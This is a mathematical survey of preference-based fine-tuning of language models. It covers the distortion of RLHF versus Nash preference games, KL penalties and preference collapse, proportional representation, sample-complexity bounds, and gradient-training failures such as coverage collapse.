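Users aren't necessarily better off when the majority gets its way. Suppose the two voters who prefer red value it at 1 and blue at 0, while the other three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9. Red is worth 0.94 on average and blue only 0.6, so the Borda rule makes the better choice here. Comparisons give no information about how strongly people feel if everyone always votes for their favourite, but they give some if choices are noisy, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently.

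### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues model users' choices as noisy. Each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(b · (u(x) − u(y))). The sharpness b describes how reliably people choose what they value more. At b = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. At the same sharpness, the three voters in the red and blue example would choose blue over red only 62% of the time, and red would win 62% of all comparisons.

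Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy over all users. The *distortion* of a training method is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

U(best policy) / U(policy that the method produces)

with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the achievable average utility.

The main tool is a lemma that replaces the curved function σ with straight lines. Let k = (σ(b) − ½)/b, which is about 0.099 at b = 5. For any two responses,

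P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ b · [¼ · U(x) − k · U(y)]

To prove the lemma, take a single user. If the user values x at least as much as y, σ lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope ¼, so the user's margin for x is at most b · ¼ · (u(x) − u(y)). If the user values y more, σ lies below the line joining its values at −b and 0, which has slope k, so the margin is at most b · k · (u(x) − u(y)). Since utilities aren't negative and k is at most ¼, both expressions are at most b · [¼ · u(x) − k · u(y)]. Averaging over users gives the lemma.

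The bound for the preference game follows in one step. Let π° be the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium π* doesn't lose to it, so

0 ≤ P(π* ≻ π°) − ½ ≤ b · [¼ · U(π*) − k · U(π°)]

and therefore

U(π°)/U(π*) ≤ 1/(4k) = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

The distortion is 2.53 at b = 5. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, which corresponds to b = 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34.

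No method can do better if each user contributes a single comparison. Suppose b = 5 and 19.9% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits evenly, because the minority's strong preference for A offsets the majority's weak preference against it. The data therefore can't show which response is A, even though A is worth 0.199 on average and each of the others 0.080. With many responses, any method will usually miss A and lose a factor of about 2.5. This ratio rises towards the full 2.53 as the majority's utility falls from 0.1 towards zero and the minority shrinks to match. The loss comes from the pairwise data, since no method can guarantee better use of it than the preference game.

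For the Borda rule, the proof has to apply the lemma twice. The Borda winner wins at least half its comparisons against responses drawn from μ, which bounds the utility of a typical response from μ. A second comparison links this typical utility to that of the best response. Each step can lose a factor of 1/(4k), so the bound is the square of that factor, which is 6.42 at b = 5. The true worst case may be lower. Gölz and colleagues construct populations on which the Borda rule does badly, and their formula gives a ratio of 3.48 at b = 5. So without a penalty, the game's worst case is better by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5.

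### Distortion under a KL constraint

In practice, training limits how far the policy may drift from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues model this limit as a cap on the KL divergence between the two and compare each method with the best policy under the same cap. RLHF's worst case is far worse with the cap than without it.

The example has three responses, A, B and C. A small minority of users values B at 1 and the other two at 0. The large majority values C at 1, A at 1/b and B at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve C, but the reference model almost never gives C and splits its probability equally between A and B. A KL budget of 1 lets the policy move all the probability to A or to B, but not make C common.

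At b = 5, a minority of 2.3% is enough to make RLHF favour the worse option. B wins 2.94% of its comparisons with C because the minority strongly prefers it, while A wins 2.91% of its comparisons with C. B therefore gets the higher score, and the RLHF policy outputs B almost every time. But A is worth 0.195 on average and B only 0.023, a ratio of 8.5. At b = 10, a much smaller minority has the same effect, and the ratio is about 640. In general, the distortion grows exponentially with b.

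The game avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 71% of the time. RLHF has to give each response one score, and because the data contains so few comparisons between A and B, their scores depend almost entirely on how they do against C.

| | Worst-case ratio at b = 5, no KL constraint | Worst-case ratio at b = 5, with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the preference game | 2.53 | 2.53 |
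| RLHF | between 3.48 and 6.42 | at least 8.5 |

Removing the constraint therefore improves the guarantee for RLHF. In the example, it would let the policy give C, which has both the highest score and the highest utility. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. If trainers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing each independently, the constrained ratio has no upper limit, even for fixed b.

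It is unclear how often real training resembles this example. The example needs comparisons that concentrate on a response the reference model almost never gives, but a standard pipeline draws its pairs from the fine-tuned model, which is also the reference. Gölz and colleagues do not determine the distortion of RLHF when pairs are drawn this way. They have only the lower bound from the unconstrained setting, which is roughly b when b is large.

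The game's bound doesn't change under a constraint because the proof only requires the best policy to be one of the equilibrium's possible opponents. The proof works for any closed, convex set of policies, including one defined by a different measure of distance from the reference model. With a penalty instead of a constraint, the equilibrium achieves at least 1/2.53 of the utility of any policy that is no further from the reference model than the equilibrium is.

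This guarantee is much weaker than the same number without a penalty. At τ = 0.01, the regularised equilibrium almost never produces the earlier 100-token answer, which has reference probability e^(−100). If every user values that answer at 1 and all others at 0.01, users get a hundredth of what is achievable. The guarantee of 2.53 still holds, because no other policy that close to the reference model could produce the answer often. A method that always returned the reference model would score a perfect 1 on this measure, which is why Gölz and colleagues define distortion with a fixed cap.

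Combining the lemma with the weakened 50% guarantee gives a bound against every policy π′, near or far:

U(π_τ) ≥ 4k · U(π′) − (4τ/b) · [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)]

At b = 5 and τ = 0.001, this guarantees an average utility of at least 0.31 in the example, but at τ = 0.01 it guarantees nothing.

Most of the advantage over RLHF therefore comes from using the game, with or without a penalty. Dropping the penalty doesn't change the factor of 2.53, but makes it hold for all policies instead of only nearby ones.

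### When the majority takes everything

Average utility and Condorcet consistency both allow a policy to ignore minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the original game always gives that one, and so does unpenalised RLHF. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that such a policy is also unstable, because a shift from 51% to 49% reverses it completely.

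A penalty makes the equilibrium change gradually instead of jumping. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the same shift moves one response's equilibrium probability from 52.5% to 47.5%. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for a game that ranks AI agents. If the regulariser is strongly convex, the equilibrium moves by at most the change in preferences divided by the regulariser's strength. The guarantee therefore weakens as the penalty shrinks, and disappears when the penalty is zero.

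A policy can be smooth without representing people's preferences fairly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes *preference matching*, in which the policy gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should recommend apples 70% of the time. The paper proposes this only for prompts where the answer is a matter of taste or opinion.

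KL-penalised RLHF generally fails this test even with a perfect reward model. As in the earlier DPO example, training multiplies the reference odds by the population's odds to the power 1/τ. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that recommends apples and oranges equally often, a 70% preference for apples becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1. With τ = 1, training doesn't amplify the preference in this way, but the reference model's bias carries over to the trained model. If the reference recommends oranges 90% of the time, the trained model recommends apples only 21% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, *preference collapse*, and prove that it can happen under the standard penalty.

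They also work out which penalty would avoid it. If the objective is the reward plus a term R(π(y)), the optimum matches preferences only if R satisfies the differential equation

π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Its average over responses is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The objective then equals a constant minus KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the matching policy. The entropy term acts as a KL penalty of strength 1 towards a reference model that gives every string of text equal weight.

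On real text, this ideal penalty causes a new problem, because most strings are gibberish. Xiao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the entropy term and measured a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Lower perplexity means more natural text. The fine-tuned reference model does not reflect people's preferences well, but it does keep the output readable. Xiao and colleagues then limited the entropy term to text that resembles natural language, which reduced the divergence from the matching policy by 41% on the same model and by about 30% on a larger one, relative to standard RLHF.

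Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff of the original game, which has no penalty, can't make the matching policy its unique equilibrium, even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. This holds for any payoff that is a smooth function of the win probabilities and that trainers could learn from data. A suitable penalty makes matching possible. With Bradley–Terry preferences, log-odds as the payoff and an entropy term of strength 1 for each player, the equilibrium is exactly the matching policy, because the game splits into two separate copies of the objective of Xiao and colleagues.

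### Representation in proportion to the population

Kim and colleagues instead want each response's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Neither the Borda rule nor the maximal lottery guarantees any positive fraction. Adding a KL penalty to the game technically does, because it gives each probability a positive minimum, but that minimum is tiny at τ = 0.1, and its relative size across responses depends on the reference model.

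Pairwise data isn't enough to implement the obvious solution, which is to pick a person at random and give that person's favourite response. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of half the population.

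The data do provide an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is y. These people all prefer y to any alternative, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate against another response. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the five-voter example, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green, which match the shares of first choices. In the two populations where every pair splits evenly, each response gets a third, so a favourite of half the people receives two-thirds of its share. With three responses, no method based on pairwise win rates can guarantee each response more than two-thirds of its share, and the best guarantee shrinks as the number of responses grows.

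Proportional representation is incompatible with Condorcet consistency. In the five-voter example, a Condorcet-consistent policy never gives red, although 40% of the voters rank it first. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves their policy gradually from proportional shares towards a Condorcet-consistent rule, and they measured the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and the preference game won 78% and 77% of comparisons against a random recommendation, but each gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional policy won 60%, and gave every film a probability equal to at least 49% of its share of first choices.

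## Proofs about learning from limited preference data

Most of the convergence theorems assume that the win probabilities are known. In practice, trainers estimate them from comparisons, and each comparison takes an annotator's time, so the number of comparisons can matter more than the number of updates. With a KL penalty of fixed strength, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimum can grow as slowly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the worst case without a penalty. These rates refer to different optima, and the penalty's advantage disappears when we measure both methods on the original objective.

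Many of these results bound *regret*, which here means the total shortfall of the policies used over T rounds. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall is about 1/√T, and reaching an average of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. If regret grows like log T, about 1/ε rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the penalty squares the error

Take the ordinary RLHF objective with Bradley–Terry scores r, and suppose the trainer has only estimates r̂. Write Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) for the error, and π̂ for the penalised optimum computed from r̂. By the identity behind DPO, π̂ falls short of the true optimum π* by exactly τ · KL(π̂ ‖ π*). The log-probabilities of the two policies differ by Δ(y)/τ, up to a constant. For small differences, the KL divergence is about half their variance, so

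shortfall ≈ Var(Δ) / (2τ)

With n comparisons, the errors are typically of order 1/√n. The shortfall is then of order 1/(τn), and reaching ε takes about 1/(τε) comparisons.

The penalised objective is curved at its maximum, so a small change to the policy there lowers the objective very little. The unpenalised objective is linear in the policy, so its maximum is at a corner of the set of policies, and a small error in the scores can lead training to a different corner.

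Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and the better one scores 0.02 points higher, but the trainer estimates that it scores 0.02 lower. Without a penalty, the policy always gives the worse response and loses 0.02. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the policy gives the better response 45% of the time, instead of the 55% it would with a correct estimate, and the shortfall is 0.002. If both differences are 0.01 instead, the unpenalised loss halves to 0.01, while the penalised shortfall falls to a quarter, 0.0005.

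Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this argument into a theorem. Earlier analyses dropped the KL terms early in the proof and bounded the shortfall by the size of the error, which gives a sample bound of order 1/ε² with or without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues keep the KL terms and bound the shortfall by 1/τ times the average of Δ² under the optimal policy for some reward function between r and r̂.

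They also prove a lower bound. On the hardest problems, any algorithm needs a number of samples of order

min( 1/(τε), 1/ε² )

times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward models. The first term is smaller only when ε is below τ, so the penalty helps only if the trainer wants an accuracy finer than the penalty strength. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000,000. With τ = 0.001, they are equal.

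*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same transition for regret. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K options and observes a noisy reward. The regret is at most about K · log²T/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty, but when the penalty is weak it scales as √(KT) and no longer depends on τ. Because of the logarithm, the penalty must be considerably stronger before the first bound is the smaller one. With ten options, a million rounds and the hidden factors set to one, τ must be above 0.6.

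### What the data must cover

A small average error is useful only if the error is also small on the responses that the trained policy will give. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, D². It is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward models' squared disagreement on a single response to their average squared disagreement on the reference model's responses. If the reward can be any function of the response, D² is about 1/p, where p is the smallest reference probability, because two candidates may differ only on the rarest response. If the reward is a linear function of k features, a well-chosen reference model can bring D² down to about k.

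The algorithm collects data in two stages. The first draws about D²/τ² samples from the reference model, enough to bring every estimated score within τ of the truth. The optimal policy for these scores then gives every response at least e⁻⁴ (about 1/55) of the probability it has under the policy in the error bound. The second stage draws about 1/(τε) samples from this intermediate policy, and the final fit uses both sets. Poor coverage therefore adds a fixed number of samples instead of multiplying the number needed for a given accuracy. If the data are comparisons instead of direct ratings, both stages need more samples by a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the scores, because a comparison between two responses of very different quality has a nearly certain outcome and gives little information.

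*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved the first log T regret bound for preferences that no score fits. In each round, its algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. It then refits a preference model to all the comparisons so far and uses that model's regularised equilibrium as the next policy. The paper calls this *greedy* because the algorithm uses its estimates without adjustment, whereas standard methods add a bonus for uncertain options so that the learner tries them.

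The penalty makes the bonus unnecessary. Every possible regularised equilibrium gives each response between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its reference probability. Samples from the reference model therefore cover everything the equilibrium might use, at worst thinly. The thin coverage reappears as a factor in the regret bound:

regret = O( e^(1/τ) · d · log(NT) )

N is the number of candidate preference models, and d measures how often a new comparison can still separate candidates that agree on all the earlier ones. The factor is 2.7 at τ = 1, which the paper's simulations use, but it rises to 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01. The version for a fixed dataset needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, but its leading factor is e^(8/τ), which is about 3,000 even at τ = 1.

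In a fixed dataset, a response that the annotators saw only a few times may look much better than it is. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of rarely seen responses. Ye and colleagues earlier used pessimism to learn regularised preference games with an error of order 1/√n. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, show that an error of order 1/n is possible without it. Their algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares, then solves the regularised game with them.

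The proof uses the same cancellation as the proof that the regularised equilibrium is unique. The estimated and true games are both zero-sum, so the error matrix is antisymmetric and contributes nothing when we multiply it on both sides by the difference between the two equilibria. What remains is E, the largest error in any response's estimated payoff against the true equilibrium. The total difference in probability between the estimated and true equilibria, summed over both players, is at most 2E/τ. The duality gap in the regularised game is then at most

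(2/τ + 10/τ³) · E²

With more data, E² falls in proportion to C/n, where C is a coverage constant. At τ = 0.1, the factor in front is 10,020, and almost all of it comes from the cubic term. Zhang and colleagues also replace the exact solution with self-play on the fitted payoffs. The guarantee then covers the last policy, with an extra error of order 1/(τ√T) after T updates.

The constant C is finite only if the dataset covers *unilateral deviations*, which are pairs where one response comes from the equilibrium and the other can be any response. Covering the equilibrium alone isn't enough. If the dataset compares only responses A and B, it doesn't show whether a third response beats them both, unless the candidate preference models link the third response's results to those of A and B.

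This condition is hard to check, because the trainer doesn't know the equilibrium in advance. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) replaces it with coverage of deviations from the reference model, which the trainer knows. The paper's theorem also gives a 1/n rate and extends to games with m players whose interests need not be opposed, but the bound includes a factor of e^(m/τ), which for two players is about 500 million at τ = 0.1.

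### The same bounds on the original objective

All these rates measure distance to a penalised optimum. The bias bound from the earlier sections converts them into guarantees for the original game. The calculation below follows from the published bounds but is not a theorem in any of these papers.

Suppose the learned policy has a gap of at most ε/2 in the regularised game. In the original game, its gap can be larger by at most the bias bound, 2τ · log(1/p), where p is again the smallest reference probability. To keep the total below ε, we choose τ as in EGPO's conversion:

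τ = ε / (4 · log(1/p))

A sample bound of order 1/(τε), with ε/2 in place of ε, then becomes

2/(τε) = 8 · log(1/p) / ε²

If p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, then 1/(τε) is 1,000 at τ = 0.1. Guaranteeing the same accuracy in the original game requires τ to be about 0.0011, and the converted bound is then 184,000. The unpenalised rate 1/ε² is 10,000. These figures leave out each theorem's constants, so only their growth with ε is reliable.

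The bounds that depend more strongly on τ become much worse. The table omits constants and all logarithmic factors except L = log(1/p), and it treats the coverage terms as fixed.

| Result | Samples for error ε with the penalty | Samples for error ε in the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, two stages | D²/τ² + 1/(τε) | (D²L² + L)/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed dataset | C/(τ³ε) | CL³/ε⁴ |
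| Wu and colleagues, greedy | d · e^(1/τ)/ε | d · p^(−4/ε)/ε |
| Chen and Zhang, two players | C · e^(2/τ)/(τε) | CL · p^(−8/ε)/ε² |

With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the factor p^(−4/ε) is 10⁴⁰.

A sharper analysis could improve the last three rows, but none could improve on 1/ε² in general. Suppose people prefer one of two responses 50.5% of the time, and the trainer doesn't know which. A policy that always gives the less popular one has a duality gap of 0.01, and identifying the more popular one with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 comparisons. With a majority of 55%, the gap is ten times as large and about 270 comparisons are enough. Both counts are the same with any penalty, because a penalty doesn't change how much information a comparison carries.

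In the regularised game, such a small majority hardly matters. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the regularised equilibrium gives the more popular response 51.2% of the time. Keeping the reference model and collecting no data would leave a gap of only 0.00006 in the regularised game, compared with 0.005 in the original game. Much of the fast rate comes from this insensitivity to small majorities.

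The fast rate therefore saves comparisons if trainers want to stay near the reference model for its own sake, because the regularised equilibrium is then their goal. If they use the penalty only to find an equilibrium of the original game, it saves none in the worst case. The conversion is too cautious for games with clear majorities, where the bias can be far below its bound, but learning without the penalty also needs few comparisons in those games.

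### A response that INPO never samples

These learning theorems assume either good coverage or an algorithm that computes the equilibrium of a fitted preference model. INPO meets neither condition, because it samples pairs from its current policy and fits the next policy directly to the results. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially in 1/τ.

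The bad instance has three responses, a, b and c. Everyone prefers a to b and b to c, while a and c tie. The reference model gives a and c with probability e^(−1/(4τ)) each, which is 0.67% at τ = 0.05, and otherwise gives b. At the same τ, the regularised equilibrium gives a about 77% of the time, b 9% and c 14%.

In the first round, INPO draws its pairs from the reference model. If every draw is b, each comparison sets b against itself, and INPO's loss is the same for every policy. The reference model is then a minimiser, so the next round can start from the same policy. Nothing changes until a pair contains a or c, which happens with probability at most 4 · e^(−1/(4τ)) for each pair. If the total number of comparisons is below e^(1/(4τ))/8, INPO therefore makes no progress with probability at least one half. An opponent that always gives a wins almost every comparison against this unchanged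 policy, and still scores about ¾ after the KL penalty.

At τ = 0.05, the exponential e^(1/(4τ)) is about 148, a delay of only a few dozen comparisons. At τ = 0.01, it is 7 × 10¹⁰, and the proposition rules out reliable progress with fewer than about nine billion comparisons.

The wait depends on τ partly because the paper builds the instance so that the reference probability of response a shrinks along with τ. With a fixed reference model, the wait is about 1/p for any τ, as it was for the one-in-a-million response in the opening section. τ matters because a weaker penalty allows the equilibrium to favour responses that the reference model gives more rarely. At τ = 0.01, the equilibrium gives response a 78% of the time, although its reference probability is about 10⁻¹¹. Removing the penalty wouldn't help, because an unpenalised method that starts from the same model and samples from itself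 draws the same useless pairs.

Real fine-tuning doesn't seem to resemble this instance. In the paper's experiments, τ was at most 0.0025, so the exponential was at least e¹⁰⁰, yet INPO with its default settings improved on the initial model.

The paper's remedy, *Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization* (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer, whose only job is to supply informative responses. Each round has three steps:

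1. ENPO samples pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates the win rate of every response collected so far against the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy with a squared loss like INPO's, plus a term that rewards high likelihood on the current policy's own samples. This term keeps the new policy close to the old one.
3. It picks a new explorer. The search looks for a policy whose samples would best expose a disagreement between the new policy and some alternative, relative to how far the existing pairs already limit that disagreement.

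In the bad instance, pairs of b against b don't limit how policies can differ on a. The third step therefore selects a candidate that gives a or c often, so it doesn't take 1/p draws for the missing response to appear.

ENPO's regret grows like √T and depends polynomially, rather than exponentially, on 1/τ. It still needs about 26 million comparisons for 100 rounds, because in round t it re-estimates about t² win rates with t queries each. Better sampling could probably reduce these batches, according to the paper. ENPO outputs either the mixture of its policies or the best of them, so the theorem doesn't cover the last policy.

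A more basic limitation of the proof is that it assumes a finite class of candidate policies that already contains the equilibrium and almost every exact update. ENPO finds *a* because it can search this class for a policy that often gives *a*. For a language model, that would mean searching over networks, and the paper's fine-tuning version replaces the search with an approximation that takes less compute.

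A further variant, BENPO, restores the fast rate, with a total gap over T rounds of order d · log T/τ and without the greedy method's exponential factor. It does this by fitting an explicit preference model, solving the regularised game exactly in every round and searching for the responses where the model's uncertainty is greatest. By the conversion above, its guarantee for the original game is of order d · log(1/p)/ε², which has the same dependence on ε as unpenalised learning.

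### Learning the original game from noisy results

For unpenalised games, the average policy has long had a guarantee of order 1/√t after t noisy rounds. A guarantee for the last policy is harder to prove, because the learner must play well in every late round while still collecting information. The achievable rate depends on what each player observes.

When a player learns only whether its own response won, a win is weak evidence that the response is good, because the opponent may have been strong or weak. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent results by Fiegel and colleagues, who showed that under this restriction the best possible rate for the last policy's gap is t^(−1/3) on average and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds at t^(−1/4), compared with four times as many at t^(−1/2).

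Hait and colleagues prove that a rate of t^(−1/2) is possible with high probability if each player also sees the opponent's response. Preference learning already meets this condition, because the trainer draws both responses, shows them to the annotator and records which one won, so every result belongs to a known entry of the preference matrix. The slower rates apply to players who hide their moves from each other, a restriction that no preference dataset has.

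An example in the paper shows why the problem is still difficult even with this information. Response 1 always beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3 by an unknown small margin, and responses 1 and 3 tie. To find out whether "always 3" is safe, the learner has to compare 3 with 2, even though 2 is a terrible response to play because it always loses to 1. In a game, the learner can't simply discard losing responses, because it may need samples of a bad response to judge a good one. Mixing the best current policy with some uniform exploration, the obvious compromise, gives a rate of only t^(−1/4).

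Hait and colleagues solve this with a regulariser that fades. They divide training into periods, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each period, they estimate the matrix from the previous period's results and solve the estimated game with a penalty proportional to

Σ_y log(1/π(y))

This *log-barrier* grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so every response keeps some chance of being sampled. Up to a constant, it equals the number of responses times the KL divergence from the uniform policy to π, which reverses the usual direction. Its weight falls like 1/√t, so the target is an equilibrium of the original game. The barrier also keeps any response's probability from growing by more than a factor of 16d between periods, where d is now the number of responses. The previous period's data therefore always provide some coverage of the new policy, much as the first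 stage of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm prepares for the second.

The earlier bound on the gap is of order d²/√t after t comparisons, so reaching a gap of ε takes about d⁴/ε² comparisons. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces the bound to √(d/t), or d/ε² comparisons, and shows that no algorithm can do better for zero-sum games in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm plays a running average of an auxiliary learner's policies, mixed with a baseline from the previous phase. Each phase halves the guaranteed gap, and its average becomes the next baseline. The guarantee covers the single policy played in each round, even though the method uses averaging.

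The constants are large. With ten responses and 95% confidence, the first phase alone takes at least 48 million comparisons and only halves the guaranteed gap, from 2 (the largest possible value on the paper's scale) to 1.

For language models, the dependence on d is a greater obstacle than the dependence on ε. Both unpenalised theorems treat every response as a separate row of a matrix, so comparisons of one response teach nothing about another. There are so many possible texts that annotators could never make d/ε² comparisons. The penalised theorems replace d with the size and coverage of a class of reward or preference models, which can be much smaller if similar responses share features. This difference comes from how the theorems represent preferences, not from the penalty. Trainers also don't always need a good policy in every round. A laboratory that pays annotators before release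 can sample bad responses freely, and the quality of each intermediate policy matters only if the laboratory collects comparisons from its users.

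## Proofs about gradient training of parameterised policies

Most of the theorems so far assume that training can change each response's probability directly. Language model training instead takes small gradient steps on weights shared by all responses, so it changes the probabilities indirectly. The main guarantees for this kind of training require a strong penalty for moving away from some nearby policy, which doesn't have to be the initial model.

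### What gradient steps change

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if every mixture of two available policies is also available. If a network could represent only "always A", "always B" and "always C", each policy in the three-response cycle would lose to another, so there would be no equilibrium. The choice of loss can also matter when the network is limited. Zhang shows that maximising a penalised reward and fitting log-probabilities by least squares lead to the same policy if the network can represent the optimum, but may not if it can't.

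A more serious difference appears even when every response has its own parameter. Write π(y) ∝ exp(θ_y). With a reward r in place of the win probability, multiplicative weights raises θ_y by η · r(y). Gradient ascent on the average reward, known as REINFORCE and the basis of PPO and GRPO, raises it by

α · π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where α is the learning rate. The extra factor π(y) reflects how often the policy samples the response. Once a response has become rare, its parameter hardly moves, however good the response is.

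### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that this can slow training exponentially. It measures a policy's *response coverage* by

C(π) = average over prompts x of 1 / π(optimal responses to x)

C is the average number of samples it takes to see an optimal response, so a lower C means better coverage. A few prompts with very unlikely optimal responses can dominate this average. If the optimal response to one prompt in a thousand has a probability of one in a million, C is at least 1,000.

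The paper's example has one prompt. Let ε be the target accuracy. Response 1 has reward 1, response 2 has reward 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε bad responses have reward 0. Training starts from a base model that gives response 1 with probability 1/6 and response 2 with probability 1/3, and splits the remaining half equally among the bad responses. The base model's coverage coefficient is 6. Drawing 26 responses from it and keeping the best would find response 1 more than 99% of the time.

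At ε = 0.01, response 2 has a reward of 0.97 and the base model's average reward is 0.49. The first REINFORCE step raises θ₁ by 0.085α and θ₂ by 0.16α, because response 2 is twice as common as response 1 and has almost as high a reward. The average reward rises as the bad responses lose probability, mostly to response 2. Response 1 soon starts to lose probability too, which further slows the growth of θ₁. Training then stalls with an average reward near 0.97.

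The theorem covers every ε up to 1/64, every learning rate up to 1/5, and any penalty towards the base model, including none. Suppose the average reward eventually comes within ε of the best and stays there. Then at some earlier step the coverage cost was above e^(1/(4√ε))/7, although the average reward had been rising until then. Training also took at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · α · √ε)

steps. At ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, these bounds are a coverage cost of 10 billion and 57 billion steps. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so the collapse doesn't depend on sampling noise or on interference between responses.

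### Why a penalty to the base model is too weak

To come within ε of the best reward, the policy has to give response 1 at least two-thirds of the time. The base model gives it half as often as response 2, so training must multiply the odds of response 1 over response 2 by four. The penalised optimum multiplies them by e^(3ε/τ), so τ can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.022 at ε = 0.01. If τ is larger, even the penalised optimum falls more than ε short of the best reward.

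A penalty this weak does little to stop the early collapse. It adds τ · log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) to each response's reward. When the probability of response 1 has fallen from 17% to 1%, this term is only 0.06, and the gradient multiplies it by the response's small probability.

The penalty still makes a difference. Without it, the paper's lower bound on the number of steps grows like e^(1/(16ε)), which exceeds 10²⁶⁹ at ε = 0.0001. Two lower bounds can't show that one method is faster than the other, but an approximate solution of the training equations at ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2 suggests a large gap. With the strongest permitted penalty, the probability of response 1 falls to about 0.2%, then overtakes that of response 2 after tens of thousands of steps. With no penalty, it falls to about 10⁻¹³ and takes around 10¹⁵ steps to overtake. Exact multiplicative weights with η = 1 and no penalty would reach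 the target in 47 updates, so the collapse is caused by gradient training.

According to the paper, online DPO is prone to the same collapse if it draws pairs from the current policy but keeps the base model as its reference, because the two objectives have the same optimum. A more direct reason is that with observed rewards, a squared loss and fresh samples at every step, the gradient of online DPO is a constant multiple of the penalised REINFORCE gradient, so both methods follow the same path.

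### Resetting the reference

The paper's remedy, *approximate policy mirror descent* (APMD), uses the reference resets described in the opening section. Each round takes gradient steps with a penalty for moving away from the latest policy, and the penalty can stay strong because the reference moves. After T rounds, each solved exactly, the average reward is within τ · log C / T of the best, where C is the base model's coverage coefficient.

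Gradient steps never solve a round exactly, so the main theorem allows an error. If every round ends within a KL divergence of

1 / (64 · C · T² · log(eT))

of its optimum, the final policy is within τ · log(2C)/T of the best reward. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did. "Most" is a fairly weak guarantee, since for T = 100 it means at least 79% of prompts. In the example with ε = 0.01 and τ = 1, the theorem asks for 249 rounds, each accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. This is strict, but far looser than the errors COMAL's theorem allows.

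To show that gradient steps can reach this accuracy, the paper assumes *softmax linear policies*:

π(y | x) ∝ exp(φ(x, y) · θ)

The features φ are fixed, training changes only θ, and the reward is also linear in the features, r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ*. This setup models training on top of a frozen network. The optimum of a round that starts at θ_t has parameters θ_t + θ*/τ, so the policy class always contains it.

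Let B be the largest length of a feature vector times the length of θ*. With τ = B, no response's probability at the round's optimum is more than e⁴, or about 55, times its current probability. A response that the round should favour therefore can't become too rare to learn. A simplified PPO without clipping then takes on the order of C · B³/ε³ gradient steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and about d times as many samples, where d is the number of features. A pairwise method, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward, takes the same order of steps. It resembles online DPO, but with a moving reference.

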